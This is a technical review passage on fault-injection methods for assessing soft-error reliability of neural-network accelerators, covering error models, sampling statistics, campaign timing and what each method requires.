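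Yi He defines a flip-flop's reuse factor as the largest number of outputs that a one-cycle flip there can corrupt. For a flip-flop that feeds the multipliers, the engineer has to know:

1. how many cycles the flip-flop can hold the wrong value
2. which compute units read it in each of those cycles
3. how long each unit keeps using it, and which outputs the unit computes in that time

Yi He applied this to a version of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, with 16 multiply-accumulate units. Each input goes to all 16 units, which compute different channels, so a bit flip in an input corrupts the same position in 16 feature maps. Each weight goes to one unit, which reuses it for 16 consecutive outputs in one feature map. If a bit in the weight flips after the fifth output, only the last 11 are wrong. The table gives the resulting error models for a convolution.

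| Location of the flip | Share of flip-flops | Error model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and weights, before the on-chip buffer | 17.8% | Flip a bit of one input or weight, for every output that uses it |
| Inputs, after the buffer | 12.5% | Flip a bit of one input, for 16 outputs |
| Weights, after the buffer | 10.3% | Flip a bit of one weight, for up to 16 outputs |
| Partial sums and outputs | 48.2% | Flip a bit of one partial sum or output |
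| Local control, such as a signal that marks a product as valid | 4.1% | Replace one output with a random value |
| Global control, such as the size of the layer | 7.3% | Count the run as a failure |

Ordinary application-level faults, which corrupt one input, weight or output, are already close to the right model for about 66 percent of these flip-flops. FIdelity is more accurate for the remaining third and also gives the proportions in which to mix the different faults.

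To check the models, Yi He injected 10,000 faults into an RTL simulation of each of six layers, all using 16-bit floats. Of the 60,000 faults, 10,028 corrupted the layer's output or made the simulation time out. For all 8,262 of these that began on the data path, FIdelity's models produced the same wrong values in the same places as the simulation. For the 138 in local control, the models correctly predicted which output would be wrong but not its value, which FIdelity picks at random. About 9.5 percent of the faults in global control were harmless, so counting them all as failures slightly overstates their effect.

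This is strong evidence that the models capture what a fault does once it has an effect. It is weaker evidence about how often faults have no effect, because Yi He compared only unmasked faults. FIdelity estimates the share of idle flip-flops separately, from the network's structure and a performance model of the chip, and any error in that estimate carries over to the failure rate.

A pattern's probability matters as much as its shape. Tyagi and colleagues tested their formula for these probabilities on a small 7×7 convolution by flipping every bit of every flip-flop in every cycle, which took 2.629 billion RTL injections. The formula matched the results well, but such an exhaustive test would be infeasible on a full-sized network.

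Yi He used FIdelity to run 46 million software injections on five networks. For the object detector YOLO, Yi He estimated that the unprotected flip-flops had a failure rate of 9.5 FIT, counting any change of more than 10 percent in the detection score as a failure. Yi He calculates that the strictest level of the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 would allow these flip-flops about 0.2 FIT. Global control flip-flops contributed the most to the failure rates, although they make up a small share of all flip-flops.

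### Measuring patterns on a GPU

GPUs have a less predictable schedule, and many of their registers hold addresses or counters with no counterpart in the network. Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*, therefore measured the patterns instead of deriving them. They ran 11 operators from the object detector YOLOv3, each one alone, on an NVIDIA Kepler GPU, with inputs based on a real run of the network. Using SASSIFI, they flipped 360,000 register bits, one per run, and collected 137,004 corrupted outputs, which they sorted by the number, size and position of the wrong values.

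| Position of the wrong values | Three convolutions | Batch normalization | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single value | 41–51% | 77.8% | 90.3% |
| One row of a feature map | 12–19% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| The same position in several feature maps | 21–33% | 12.7% | 0% |
| The same position in several feature maps, plus a row in at least one | 12–16% | 1.1% | 0% |
| No regular pattern | 0.2–1.8% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

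An error in an addition rarely spreads because each thread computes its own output, but in convolutions and batch normalization, threads exchange data through shared memory, so one thread's error can reach many others. Error size also depended on the operator. For most operators, the wrong values usually differed from the correct ones by no more than 1, but for additions, the wrong values were mostly zeros.

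Bolchini and colleagues built these patterns into a tool called CLASSES. It pauses the network in TensorFlow after a chosen operator, picks a pattern at random according to the measured frequencies, corrupts the operator's output to match and lets the network continue. The tool leaves out irregular patterns because no simple rule reproduces them. Such patterns made up 6.35 percent of cases on average, but more than 11 percent for some operators.

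The team then compared CLASSES with SASSIFI on YOLOv3. They counted an output as usable if the network detected the same objects as in the fault-free run, and the two methods agreed in 98.72 percent of cases. CLASSES simulated the 137,004 errors in 15 hours, while a setup that ran the faulty operator under SASSIFI and the rest of the network in TensorFlow took 92 hours. On two small classifiers, CLASSES was 44 and 63 times faster than TensorFI.

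Bolchini and colleagues tested the patterns on the same network, GPU and list of faults they had used to find them, so the agreement doesn't show how well the patterns predict the behaviour of a new network. They also don't report how many outputs were usable, which makes the agreement hard to interpret. If 95 percent were usable, a tool that classified every output as usable would agree with SASSIFI 95 percent of the time.

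CLASSES also skips masked faults, so its failure rates are higher than the rates per register flip. Only 38 percent of the register flips corrupted an operator's output. If 10 percent of the simulated errors make YOLOv3 miss an object, about 3.8 percent of register flips would do so.

### Adding faults from hidden hardware

Patterns measured with SASSIFI leave out faults that start in a GPU's scheduler or pipeline registers. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2021 with FlexGripPlus, an open-source RTL model of a GPU. They injected more than 1.5 million soft errors into its schedulers, pipelines, arithmetic units and control logic while it ran 12 common instructions. They left out the memories because they assumed ECC protects them.

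For each instruction, they recorded the relative error in the result. An error of 100 percent, for example, doubles the value. The errors clustered in a narrow range, and fewer than 0.05 percent made a result more than 100 times too large or too small. They fitted a power law to this distribution, from which the software injector draws an error as follows:

$$\text{relative error} = x_{\min} (1 - r)^{-1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

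Here $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $x_{\min}$ is the smallest error, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly large errors become rare. With $x_{\min} = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 2$, a draw of $r = 0.5$ gives an error of 2 percent and $r = 0.99$ gives 100 percent. A modified version of NVBitFI then applies the error to an instruction's result while the full network runs on a real GPU.

These errors changed YOLOv3's output in 27 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent for single bit flips, many of which land in the low mantissa bits. For LeNet, the rates were 4 and 3 percent.

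Scheduler faults had a much larger effect when the team simulated an 8×8 tile of a matrix multiplication instead of single instructions. More than half of the wrong results from these faults had errors in all or nearly all of the tile, while pipeline faults most often corrupted a row. When the team injected these error patterns into the networks, 20 percent of the injections changed LeNet's answer and 15 percent caused serious detection errors in YOLOv3. LeNet never misclassified a digit when the team injected single bit flips or applied the measured errors to one value at a time.

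The method still cannot represent crashes. Many RTL faults hung the simulated GPU, but the team left them out of the software stage, and none of the errors they injected there caused a crash. An engineer would have to take the crash rate from the RTL results and add it separately. The team also had no data on how often soft errors occur in each part of the GPU, so they chose the mixture of faults themselves. Their later beam study of YOLOv3 had the same weakness.

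### Do the patterns transfer?

The strongest evidence that patterns don't transfer comes from comparing algorithms on a single chip. A GPU library can compute a convolution as a matrix multiplication, with a Fourier transform, or with Winograd's method, which replaces some multiplications with additions. All three give the same result apart from rounding. *Analyzing the Reliability of Alternative Convolution Implementations for Deep Learning Applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) injected 16,000 single-thread faults into each implementation on the same Ampere GPU, then used CLASSES to simulate the effects on AlexNet.

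| Result | Matrix multiplication | Fourier transform | Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that corrupted the convolution's output | 24% | 48% | 29% |
| Corrupted outputs with a single wrong value | 75.8% | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| Corrupted outputs with most of one feature map wrong | 0% | 68.2% | 2.9% |
| Simulated errors that made AlexNet misclassify | 36.1% | 88.1% | 49.4% |

Multiplying the first row by the last gives the share of faults that cause a misclassification, which is about 9 percent for matrix multiplication, 42 percent for the Fourier transform and 14 percent for Winograd. The Fourier rate is highest because each number in the transformed data contributes to the whole feature map. The software library usually selects the algorithm without displaying which one it used, so an engineer could easily apply the wrong set of patterns.

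The error patterns also affect how well a protection seems to work. When Bolchini and colleagues clipped all values to their normal range, errors in a single value caused misclassifications in only about 2 percent of cases, but errors across most of a feature map still caused them in about 58 percent of cases with the Fourier transform. An engineer who tested clipping only with single wrong values would greatly overestimate its benefit for that algorithm.

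The effect of the chip is harder to isolate. In 2022, 41 to 51 percent of the corrupted convolution outputs on the Kepler GPU had a single wrong value, compared with 75.8 percent on the Ampere GPU in 2023, even though both convolutions used matrix multiplication. The team had also changed the injector, the library and the layers, any of which could explain the difference. The RTL results of Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues may also not apply to newer GPUs, because FlexGripPlus represents a GPU architecture from 2006. The researchers expect newer GPUs to have similar schedulers and pipelines, but FlexGripPlus has no Tensor Cores.

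Number format and Tensor Cores both affect the pattern of errors. In their 2022 study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also injected random-value and warp-wide faults into matrix multiplications on a Volta GPU. With 16-bit floats, one random register value always corrupted at least two outputs, because the GPU packs two such numbers into one 32-bit register. With 32-bit floats, warp-wide faults produced a rectangle of errors in 95 percent of cases on the ordinary arithmetic units and 69 percent on Tensor Cores. The researchers attribute the difference partly to Tensor Cores rounding towards zero, which can hide small errors.

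Tile size matters too, because a scheduler fault that ruins a whole tile corrupts 64 values in an 8×8 tile and 16,384 in a 128×128 one. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that corrupting an 8×8 tile changed LeNet's output 12 times as often as their single-value errors did, while the two rates were similar for YOLOv3. LeNet's layers are much smaller, so one tile covers a larger share of each layer. *A Fault Injection Framework for AI Hardware Accelerators* (2023) likewise identifies systolic array size as something software-level injection can't easily account for.

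The direction of the error pattern can also change with the type of array. In the output-stationary array from the start of this section, a wrong weight spreads errors along a row. In a weight-stationary array, each unit keeps its weight while it computes a whole tile. *FLARE* (2026), which concerns permanent faults in such arrays, models a faulty weight register as an error in every multiplication the unit performs. A soft error in that register would affect only the multiplications after the flip, so the errors would run down a column of the output.

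Engineers should therefore treat a set of measured patterns as specific to one combination of chip, library, algorithm and number format. The same applies to the corruption statistics that Tung and colleagues offer as a basis for software error models. Those statistics also come from permanent faults. Reusing measured patterns for another network is more reasonable if the combination stays the same, though Bolchini and colleagues advise that a new network might require new measurements. FIdelity has the advantage that engineers can recalculate its patterns when the design changes.

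### Simulating one tile in hardware detail

*ENFOR-SA* avoids stored patterns. Its developers built a tool that combines PyTorch with an RTL model of Gemmini, an open-source systolic array. Each injection has these steps:

1. PyTorch runs the network up to the chosen layer.
2. The tool rewrites the layer as a matrix multiplication and extracts one tile of weights and one tile of inputs.
3. An RTL simulation of the array multiplies the tiles cycle by cycle, with one bit flipped in a chosen register at a chosen cycle.
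4. The tool puts the result back into the layer's output, and PyTorch finishes the inference.

The simulation automatically determines which outputs a wrong weight affects and how much each one changes. Because the simulation processes a single tile, the whole procedure took only 6 percent longer on average than software-only injection.

The developers tested ten image classifiers with 8-bit weights on an 8×8 output-stationary array, using 640 images and nearly 42 million faults. They counted a fault as critical if it changed the top predicted class. They measured the PVF by flipping bits in software variables and the AVF by flipping bits in the simulated array.

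| Network | PVF | AVF | PVF divided by AVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | **1.00%** | 2.7 |
| DeiT-T | **9.95%** | 0.91% | 10.9 |
| DeiT-S | 9.02% | 0.85% | 10.6 |
| ResNet18 | 1.76% | 0.64% | 2.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% | 1.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 2.11% | 0.60% | 3.5 |
| ResNet50 | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.9 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.76% | 0.29% | 2.6 |
| ResNeXt64 | 1.02% | 0.19% | 5.4 |
| ResNeXt32 | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.5 |
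| **Mean** | **2.98%** | **0.55%** | **5.4** |

On average, software-only injection overstated vulnerability by a factor of more than five. Much of this gap comes from DeiT-T and DeiT-S, the only vision transformers. For the other eight networks, the mean PVF is 1.36 percent and the mean AVF is 0.47 percent, a factor of about 2.9. The ratio of PVF to AVF ranges from 1.6 to 10.9, so an engineer can't correct a PVF by dividing it by a fixed number.

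The most vulnerable network also changes, from DeiT-T by PVF to MobileNetV2 by AVF, but the two rankings are otherwise fairly similar. Only 7 of the 45 pairs of networks swap places, compared with 23 of 55 in the GPU study by Yang and colleagues. Some of the seven swaps mean little because the networks' AVFs are so close. For example, GoogLeNet and ShuffleNet differ by 0.01 percentage points. Software-only injection therefore gave a useful ranking of networks on the same small array, even though its absolute values were far too high.

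The developers attribute the gap to masking in the hardware. Masking probably explains a large part of it, but the gap may also depend on which software variables they corrupted, which they don't specify. As the weight example showed, a flip in PyTorch can reach many more outputs than a flip in a register, which would raise the PVF even without masking. They also don't explain why the transformers have such high PVFs.

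The simulation also shows which parts of the array to protect. In ResNet50, flips in weight registers were more likely to corrupt the layer's output if they occurred in the first columns. This fits the earlier example, because a weight corrupted in the first column is multiplied by eight inputs, while one corrupted in the last column is multiplied by only one. If half of the inputs are zero at random, a flip has no effect half the time in the last column but only once in 256 times in the first.

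Bit flips in control signals produce their own error patterns. One signal indicates that new data has reached a unit, and if a flip turns it off, the unit skips one multiplication. Another makes a unit pass its total to the unit below. If a flip turns this signal on during the computation, the unit takes over the total from the unit above. The error then spreads to every unit further down the column, so faults in the upper rows are more harmful.

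*ENFOR-SA* criticizes FIdelity for replacing the results of local control faults with random values. This hardly matters in NVDLA, because such faults made up only 138 of the 10,028 unmasked cases. It could matter more in Gemmini, where one wrong control signal can corrupt a whole column with values from neighbouring units. FIdelity's method could in principle identify the affected outputs, but random numbers would poorly approximate their values.

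### Hardware outside the array

*ENFOR-SA* comp ​ares its results with those of HDFIT, an existing tool that modifies the circuit description. Given the same faults, both tools produced identical wrong outputs, which confirms that *ENFOR-SA* injects faults into the array correctly. The comparison doesn't test the rest of the accelerator, which *ENFOR-SA* leaves out because simulating the whole chip takes hundreds of times as long.

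The missing parts include the on-chip memory, the unit that moves data to and from main memory, the controller and the activation unit. The mean AVF of 0.55 percent therefore describes only the array. Suppose the array has 3,000 register bits with this AVF, and the controller has 1,000 bits with an AVF of 10 percent. If all bits flip equally often, the array causes only about 14 percent of the failures.

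The parts of the chip that *ENFOR-SA* doesn't simulate are also where crashes tend to start. In Yi He's RTL simulations of NVDLA, all 72 time-outs came from global control, which fits the beam tests on AMD's DPU. *ENFOR-SA* can't produce such failures because software feeds the tile into the array and collects the result, regardless of how the rest of the chip would have behaved.

Engineers can model faults in some of the missing hardware without more simulation. Flipping a bit in a weight or input in PyTorch is a fair model of a flip in the on-chip memory if the value stays there for the whole layer. Faults in the controller and data mover are harder to model because they may change which data the array receives or stop the array. To learn how often each happens, engineers still need an RTL simulation that includes those units or a beam test of the finished chip.

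## How long does an injection campaign take?

The length of a campaign is the number of faults multiplied by the time per fault, divided by the number of machines sharing the work. The number of faults depends on how precise the result must be, and the time per fault depends mainly on the injection method. Both vary so much that a software campaign on a small network can finish in half an hour, while running one layer 5,000 times on a fully simulated chip would take most of a year.

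### How many faults are enough?

Testing every possible fault is rarely feasible, so engineers test a random sample. Most studies choose its size with a formula from *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues, 2009):

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

- $n$ is the number of faults to inject.
- $N$ is the number of possible faults. For soft errors in registers, this counts every bit at every moment when it could flip.
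- $e$ is the margin of error, written as a fraction (0.01 for one percentage point).
- $t$ depends on the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95 percent and about 2.58 for 99 percent.
- $p$ is the probability that a fault has the outcome of interest, such as a changed class.

Nobody knows $p$ before the campaign, so engineers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. $N$ hardly matters once it is large. For a margin of one percentage point at 99 percent confidence, a million possible faults require 16,369 injections and a trillion require 16,641. For large $N$, the formula reduces to $n \approx t^2 p(1-p)/e^2$, so halving the margin requires four times as many injections.

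The formula gives the ±2.35 points that Yang and colleagues report for 3,000 faults, at 99 percent confidence. Buccellato and colleagues injected 5,000 per network, and at 95 percent confidence their margin is

$$e \approx 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.0139$$

or about 1.4 points. Only 14 percent of their configuration flips had a visible effect, and with $p = 0.14$ the margin for that figure shrinks to about one point.

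*SPINE* (2026), an injector for quantized networks, used the formula in reverse, running the campaign first and then calculating the margin it had achieved in each layer. Either way, the margin covers only sampling error, so a million flips drawn from an unrealistic error model will give a precise but wrong estimate.

### Separate answers for layers and bits

A sample large enough to assess the whole network can be far too small to assess one layer. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues showed this in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, using ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 268,346 weights. They studied permanent faults, with each weight bit stuck at 0 or 1, but the same reasoning applies to soft errors. To check the samples, they also injected all 17 million possible faults, which took about 37 days, or 0.19 seconds per fault. The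 last column below uses that average to estimate how long each sampling plan would take. All the plans aim for a margin of error of ±1 percentage point at 99 percent confidence.

| What the sample has to measure | Faults | Share of all faults | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 16,625 | 0.1% | 52 minutes |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 1.8% | 16 hours |
| Each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 28% | 10.5 days |
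| The same, with $p$ estimated for each bit | 207,837 | 1.2% | 11 hours |
| Every possible fault | 17,174,144 | 100% | 37 days |

Only 27 of the 16,625 faults in the first plan fall in the network's first layer, which gives a worst-case margin of ±25 points for that layer. Ruospo and colleagues attribute the problem to the formula's assumption that every fault in the group has the same probability of causing a failure. This is clearly false for a group that mixes top exponent bits with low mantissa bits. The assumption has little effect on the overall average, because a random sample contains the different kinds of fault in roughly the right proportions. But the average doesn't identify the most vulnerable layer or bit.

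The language-model study by Chai and colleagues has the same problem. With about 139 injections per layer, the worst-case margin of error for GPT2-large is about ±8 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, which is larger than many of the differences they report between layers.

The fourth plan in the table saves time by estimating $p$ for each bit position instead of using $p = 0.5$ for all of them. The estimate is based on how far a flip at that position moves a typical weight, which is almost nothing for the low mantissa bits. If $p$ is 0.01, the required sample is 25 times smaller. But the estimate is a guess, and if it is too low, the true margin will be wider than planned. In the check against all 17 million faults, the plan performed well, with an average margin of 0.08 points per layer.

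The share of possible faults that must be injected falls as networks grow. Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023) needed to inject only 0.07 percent of the possible faults in U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, to measure each layer and bit position to the same precision (*A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks*). A badly designed sample missed some of the network's critical parts.

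*Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) describes three campaigns on the FPGA configuration memory of a binarized network, with error margins of 0.3, 1 and 5 percentage points. The results for each layer were similar at the two smaller margins, but some differed notably at 5 points. For a large memory, the sample-size formula gives about 185,000, 16,600 and 670 faults for these margins, so the 5-point campaign was probably too small to compare layers.

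### Rare outcomes

A margin of error of a few percentage points is useless for an outcome that occurs in a fraction of a percent of runs. Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a failure rate estimated at 0.16 percent, ±5 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.16 percent.

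For rare outcomes, it makes more sense to fix the margin as a fraction $r$ of the rate itself:

$$n \approx \frac{t^2(1-p)}{r^2 p}$$

Measuring an outcome that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many faults. Measuring the DPU's crash rate of 1.12 percent to within a tenth of its value, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 34,000 faults. Measuring a rate of 0.1 percent equally precisely takes about 384,000. If 3,000 runs produce no severe failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent at the same confidence level.

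Engineers can avoid injecting more faults than necessary by working in batches and stopping when the measured margin of error is small enough. Suppose there are 50,000 possible faults and the engineer wants ±0.1 points at 99 percent confidence. With $p = 0.5$, the formula gives 48,542 injections, nearly all of them. If the first batches show a failure rate of about 1 percent, 28,400 are enough. Ruospo and colleagues found that, for MobileNetV2 at a margin of 0.01 points, working in batches reduced the number of injections by about 90 percent compared with fixing the sample in advance. However, if the first batch contains no failures, a simple calculation gives a margin of zero, and the campaign ends far too early.

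### Sampling by value

The newest sampling method, *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026), also uses the value that the fault will corrupt. The same bit flip can be severe for one value and harmless for another, so sampling both cases together wastes injections. *TreeFI* divides the values in each layer into intervals in which a given bit flip has a similar numerical effect. It injects more faults into intervals whose values are common and whose outcomes are hard to predict, then weights each interval's failure rate by how often its values occur.

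With a target of ±1 point at 99 percent confidence for each bit position in each layer, the new method needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes on an NVIDIA H100 GPU to test the layer outputs of ResNet8. An earlier method that estimates $p$ for each bit needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours. The reduction was greater for DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. The new method covered the whole network in 6 hours and 42 minutes, whereas the earlier one took 111 hours for the first three layers alone. For weights, which vary less than layer outputs, the new method reduced the number of injections by a factor of 6 to 18.

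A poor guess about which intervals matter makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, because the final weights come from the network's real values. Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings for that guess on ResNet8, and 60 of them kept every estimate within one point of the rate from an exhaustive campaign. They could not make this comparison for the transformers.

### Time per fault on an FPGA

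Sampling reduces the number of faults, but each one still takes time. Buccellato and colleagues timed their campaigns on AMD's DPU and in TensorFlow.

| Step | Configuration bit on the FPGA | Weight or layer output in software |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting the data | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Reconfiguring the chip | 9.4 s | – |
| Running 500 images | 0.9 s | 2.1 s |
| **Total per fault** | **10.5 s** | **2.8 s** |
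| **5,000 faults on one device** | **14.6 hours** | **3.9 hours** |

Software injection was almost four times faster than injection on the FPGA, but only because the FPGA spent 90 percent of its time reloading the circuit. The FPGA ran the images more than twice as fast as the workstation's RTX 4070 GPU. If inference time grows in proportion to the number of images, the FPGA would be faster overall above about 3,700 images per fault.

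Reordering the runs could also shorten the campaign. All fourteen networks received the same configuration faults, so an engineer could load each faulty circuit once and run every network on it. That would take about 22 seconds per fault instead of 147, ignoring the time to load the networks. However, if one network crashed or left wrong values in memory, it could spoil the next network's run.

### How much slower are the more detailed methods?

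Studies report very different speed ratios, partly because they compare different things.

| Study | More detailed method | Less detailed method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buccellato and colleagues | FPGA configuration bits, 10.5 s per fault | Software, 2.8 s per fault | 3.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated GPU, 1,258 machine-days | Real GPU, 10 machine-days | 126 |
| Esposito and colleagues | GPU instructions, about 96 hours | Software, about 3 hours | 32 |
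| *ENFOR-SA* | Systolic array in RTL, mean of 9.91 hours | Software, mean of 9.55 hours | 1.06 |
| *ENFOR-SA* | Whole chip in RTL, 29 minutes to 6.4 hours | Array alone in RTL, 4 to 20 s | 569 (mean) |

*ENFOR-SA* provides the fairest comparison of the two injection methods because it used the same networks, images and number of faults for both. Hardware-level injection was 6 percent slower than software injection, with slowdowns ranging from 1.3 percent for InceptionV3 to 14.7 percent for MobileNetV2. Multiplying one tile on the simulated 8×8 array takes only about 0.04 milliseconds. The convolutional networks ran on a CPU, so a faster software baseline might have made the slowdown larger, but the two transformers ran on a GPU and slowed by only about 3.5 percent.

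The 569-fold speedup is also a like-for-like comparison, but it is the average over five array sizes for one fault-free pass through ResNet50's first convolution, not for a campaign. With an 8×8 array, the pass took 76 minutes on the simulated chip and 5.9 seconds on the array alone, a factor of 785. At 76 minutes per run, 5,000 runs of this one layer would take 264 days. The speedup comes from leaving out the processor, memory and controller, so engineers can't use this shortcut to study faults in those parts.

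The ratio of 126 from Yang and colleagues reflects both a larger number of simulator runs and the slower speed of each run. They injected faults into five hardware structures in the simulator but only into destination registers on the real GPU. If every measurement used 3,000 faults, the simulator did about five times as many runs, and each run was only about 25 times slower. The 1,258 days are for a single processor core, so a server with 64 cores could finish in about 20 days. The test programs were small and general-purpose, and simulating a modern neural network would take much longer.

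The times from Esposito and colleagues are weak evidence of how fast the two methods are. The instruction-level campaign ran on one workstation with an RTX 3060 Ti, while the software campaign ran on a cluster with six V100 GPUs. If all six were busy for the full three hours, the software campaign used 18 GPU-hours, and the ratio between the campaigns falls from 32 in hours to about 5 in GPU-hours. The two campaigns also injected different numbers of faults, and the instruction-level faults were permanent.

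### Shortcuts and their biases

The simplest way to save time is to use more devices. Buccellato and colleagues used three identical boards, which would cut the 204 hours for all fourteen networks to about 68. This introduces no bias as long as the boards behave alike. Injecting the same few faults on every board would reveal any differences.

Injecting several faults per run also saves time, but the faults can interact, which complicates TensorDynamic's results, and a crash caused by one fault hides any wrong answer that another would have caused. For faults in layer outputs, it is safer to inject one fault into the outputs for each image in a batch, so that a batch of 100 images gives 100 separate results. This doesn't work for weights, because all the images share them.

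On an FPGA, rewriting a single frame avoids most of the reconfiguration time. If the write took almost no time, each fault in the DPU campaign would need about 1.1 seconds, and 5,000 faults would take about an hour and a half. But restoring the bit, like scrubbing, repairs only the circuit. Unless the engineer also resets the accelerator between runs, wrong values left by one fault can cause errors that are attributed to the next.

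FPGA tools can also skip bits that don't matter. According to *BAFFI*, by Tuzov, de Andrés and colleagues, existing tools use AMD's list of essential bits to find relevant targets. To get the error rate for the whole memory, the engineer then multiplies the result by the share of bits on the list, assuming that the other bits are harmless.

In software, an injector can save the layer outputs of the fault-free run and resume from the layer where the fault occurs. If the layers take equal time and faults are spread evenly over them, this saves about half the work. *SCI-FI* (Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez, 2023) combined this delayed start with "fault dropping", which ends the work on a fault early, and cut simulation time by up to 70 percent. Resuming gives the same answer as a full run if the computation is deterministic and the fault can't affect earlier layers. The second condition can fail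 in hardware, where a bit flip in a control register may affect several layers.

The injector can also stop early if a later layer's output matches the reference exactly, because the rest of the run will match too. If it stops when the values are only close, it will count some harmful faults as masked. *SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024) offers both a late start and an early stop for spiking networks.

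Finally, engineers can test each fault on fewer images instead of the whole test set, which campaigns typically use. *DEAR-CNN*, by Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues, addresses how to choose these images. Choosing them at random does not bias the average share of wrong answers. But if the campaign counts faults that change the predicted class of at least one image, using fewer images makes the network look more robust. The fault in the earlier example changes 0.5 percent of answers, so it would be counted 92 percent of the time with 500 images but only 22 percent of the time with 50.

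## What does each method require, and when in a design can it be used?

Application-level injection requires only a trained model and a computer, so a team can use it from the start of a project. The other methods require something that often takes longer to obtain, such as a circuit description, a working FPGA design or a finished chip. A team that designs its own chip can therefore run the most realistic tests only at the end, when changes cost the most. A team that buys a finished chip can run them much earlier but can't change the hardware.

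### What must exist first

| Method | What must exist | Main skill | What forces the team to redo the setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-level | A trained model and test data | Deep learning | A new type of layer or framework version |
| Instruction-level | A compiled program and a GPU that the tool supports | GPU programming | A new library, batch size or GPU generation |
| Microarchitecture-level | A simulator of a similar chip and a program it can run | Computer architecture | A new instruction set or memory design |
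| RTL | The circuit description, a simulator and a testbench | Digital design | A change to the circuit |
| Configuration-memory | A bitstream, a board and a map of the bits in use | FPGA design | A new bitstream or FPGA family |
| Beam test | Finished hardware and beam time | Radiation testing | A change to the chip or board |

The main risk in application-level injection is that the model in the framework may differ from the one that runs on the device. Deployment tools often convert the model's values to 8-bit integers and merge each batch normalization into the convolution before it. An injector that works on the original model then corrupts values and layers that the device doesn't have. It is safer to inject faults into the converted model, or into a copy of it that the framework can run.

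With instruction-level injection, the team has to profile the program again whenever a new batch size or library version changes the kernels. The team may also have to wait for a new version of the tool before it can test a new GPU generation.

RTL injection requires more preparation. Antmicro's *SEU vulnerability testing with Faultergeist* (2026) describes the steps for an open-source injector:

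1. A synthesis program reads the circuit description and lists the signals that can flip.
2. The user describes the particles and the chip in a configuration file, and a generator draws the time and location of each flip.
3. The user compiles the circuit for Verilator, an open-source simulator, with options that let other programs change its signals.
4. A plug-in flips the chosen bits while the simulation runs.

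The generator has one model for heavy ions and another for protons, and Antmicro checked both against irradiation data. Both models require sensitivity figures for the chip, which a team may not have before manufacturing. Without these figures, the tool can choose bit flips at random. Its example circuit is a small demonstration, so a team with a neural-network accelerator would still have to write a testbench, the program that feeds in the images and checks the results.

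*RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* shows that the measured time to failure depends on where the circuit is checked. The network filters particle-collision data on an FPGA. The team compiled source code from several tools into one RTL description with 211,245 signals, then injected a bit flip every 1.8 microseconds until the circuit failed. When they checked only the final output, the circuit seemed to run for 110 microseconds on average before failing. Adding monitors between the stages reduced the estimate to 44 microseconds, because a stage had often stalled long before an error appeared at the output.

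For configuration-memory injection, the list of bits in use is valid for only one bitstream, because the same multiplier may end up elsewhere on the chip each time the design software places and routes the circuit. AMD's DPU saves much of the design work, and Antunes and Podobas attribute its growing popularity in space research to how easy it is for people who aren't hardware experts to use. However, its users can't do RTL injection because AMD doesn't supply readable RTL.

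A beam test needs no injector, but the team has to build equipment that can record errors while the chip is in the beam. The radiation can also permanently degrade the chip.

### How Ruospo and colleagues grade the methods

In a 2023 survey, Ruospo and colleagues graded four groups of methods. The software simulation group corresponds to application-level injection, and the hardware simulation group uses an RTL or gate-level model. The platform group covers every method that runs on a real FPGA, GPU or CPU.

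| Criterion | Software simulation | Hardware simulation | Platform | Radiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Low | Medium to high | High |
| Development effort | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | Low to medium |
| Exactness (closeness to reality) | Low | Medium to high | Low to medium | Very high |
| Controllability | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Observability | High | Medium | Low | Low |
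| Early availability | High | Medium | High | Medium to low |

The exactness grade for platforms is the least useful because the group contains such different methods. Flipping a weight while a network runs on a GPU is still application-level injection, and the GPU only makes it faster. Flipping a configuration bit on the FPGA that will go into the product reproduces a real fault almost exactly. In their text, Ruospo and colleagues credit FireNN's configuration flips with "a higher level of exactness", but their table has only one grade for the whole group. If the FPGA only stands in for a future custom chip, the same flips should get a low grade, since that chip will have no such configuration memory.

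The low cost grade for hardware simulation is also questionable, because the survey defines cost to include time. In one example it gives, a single inference of a seven-layer network took about 25 minutes at RTL. At that speed, 5,000 faults would take about 87 days on one machine. The grade seems to reflect mainly that the team doesn't have to buy special devices.

The grades for development effort assume that the team builds its own injector, which is often unnecessary now. Existing tools reduce the effort of application-level injection to low for a standard PyTorch model, but it rises again if the tool doesn't support the network. Faultergeist and the CERN injector that the particle-physics team used reduce the effort for part of the work at RTL. Ruospo and colleagues found commercial fault simulators hard to use for neural networks because their makers designed them mainly for production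 testing.

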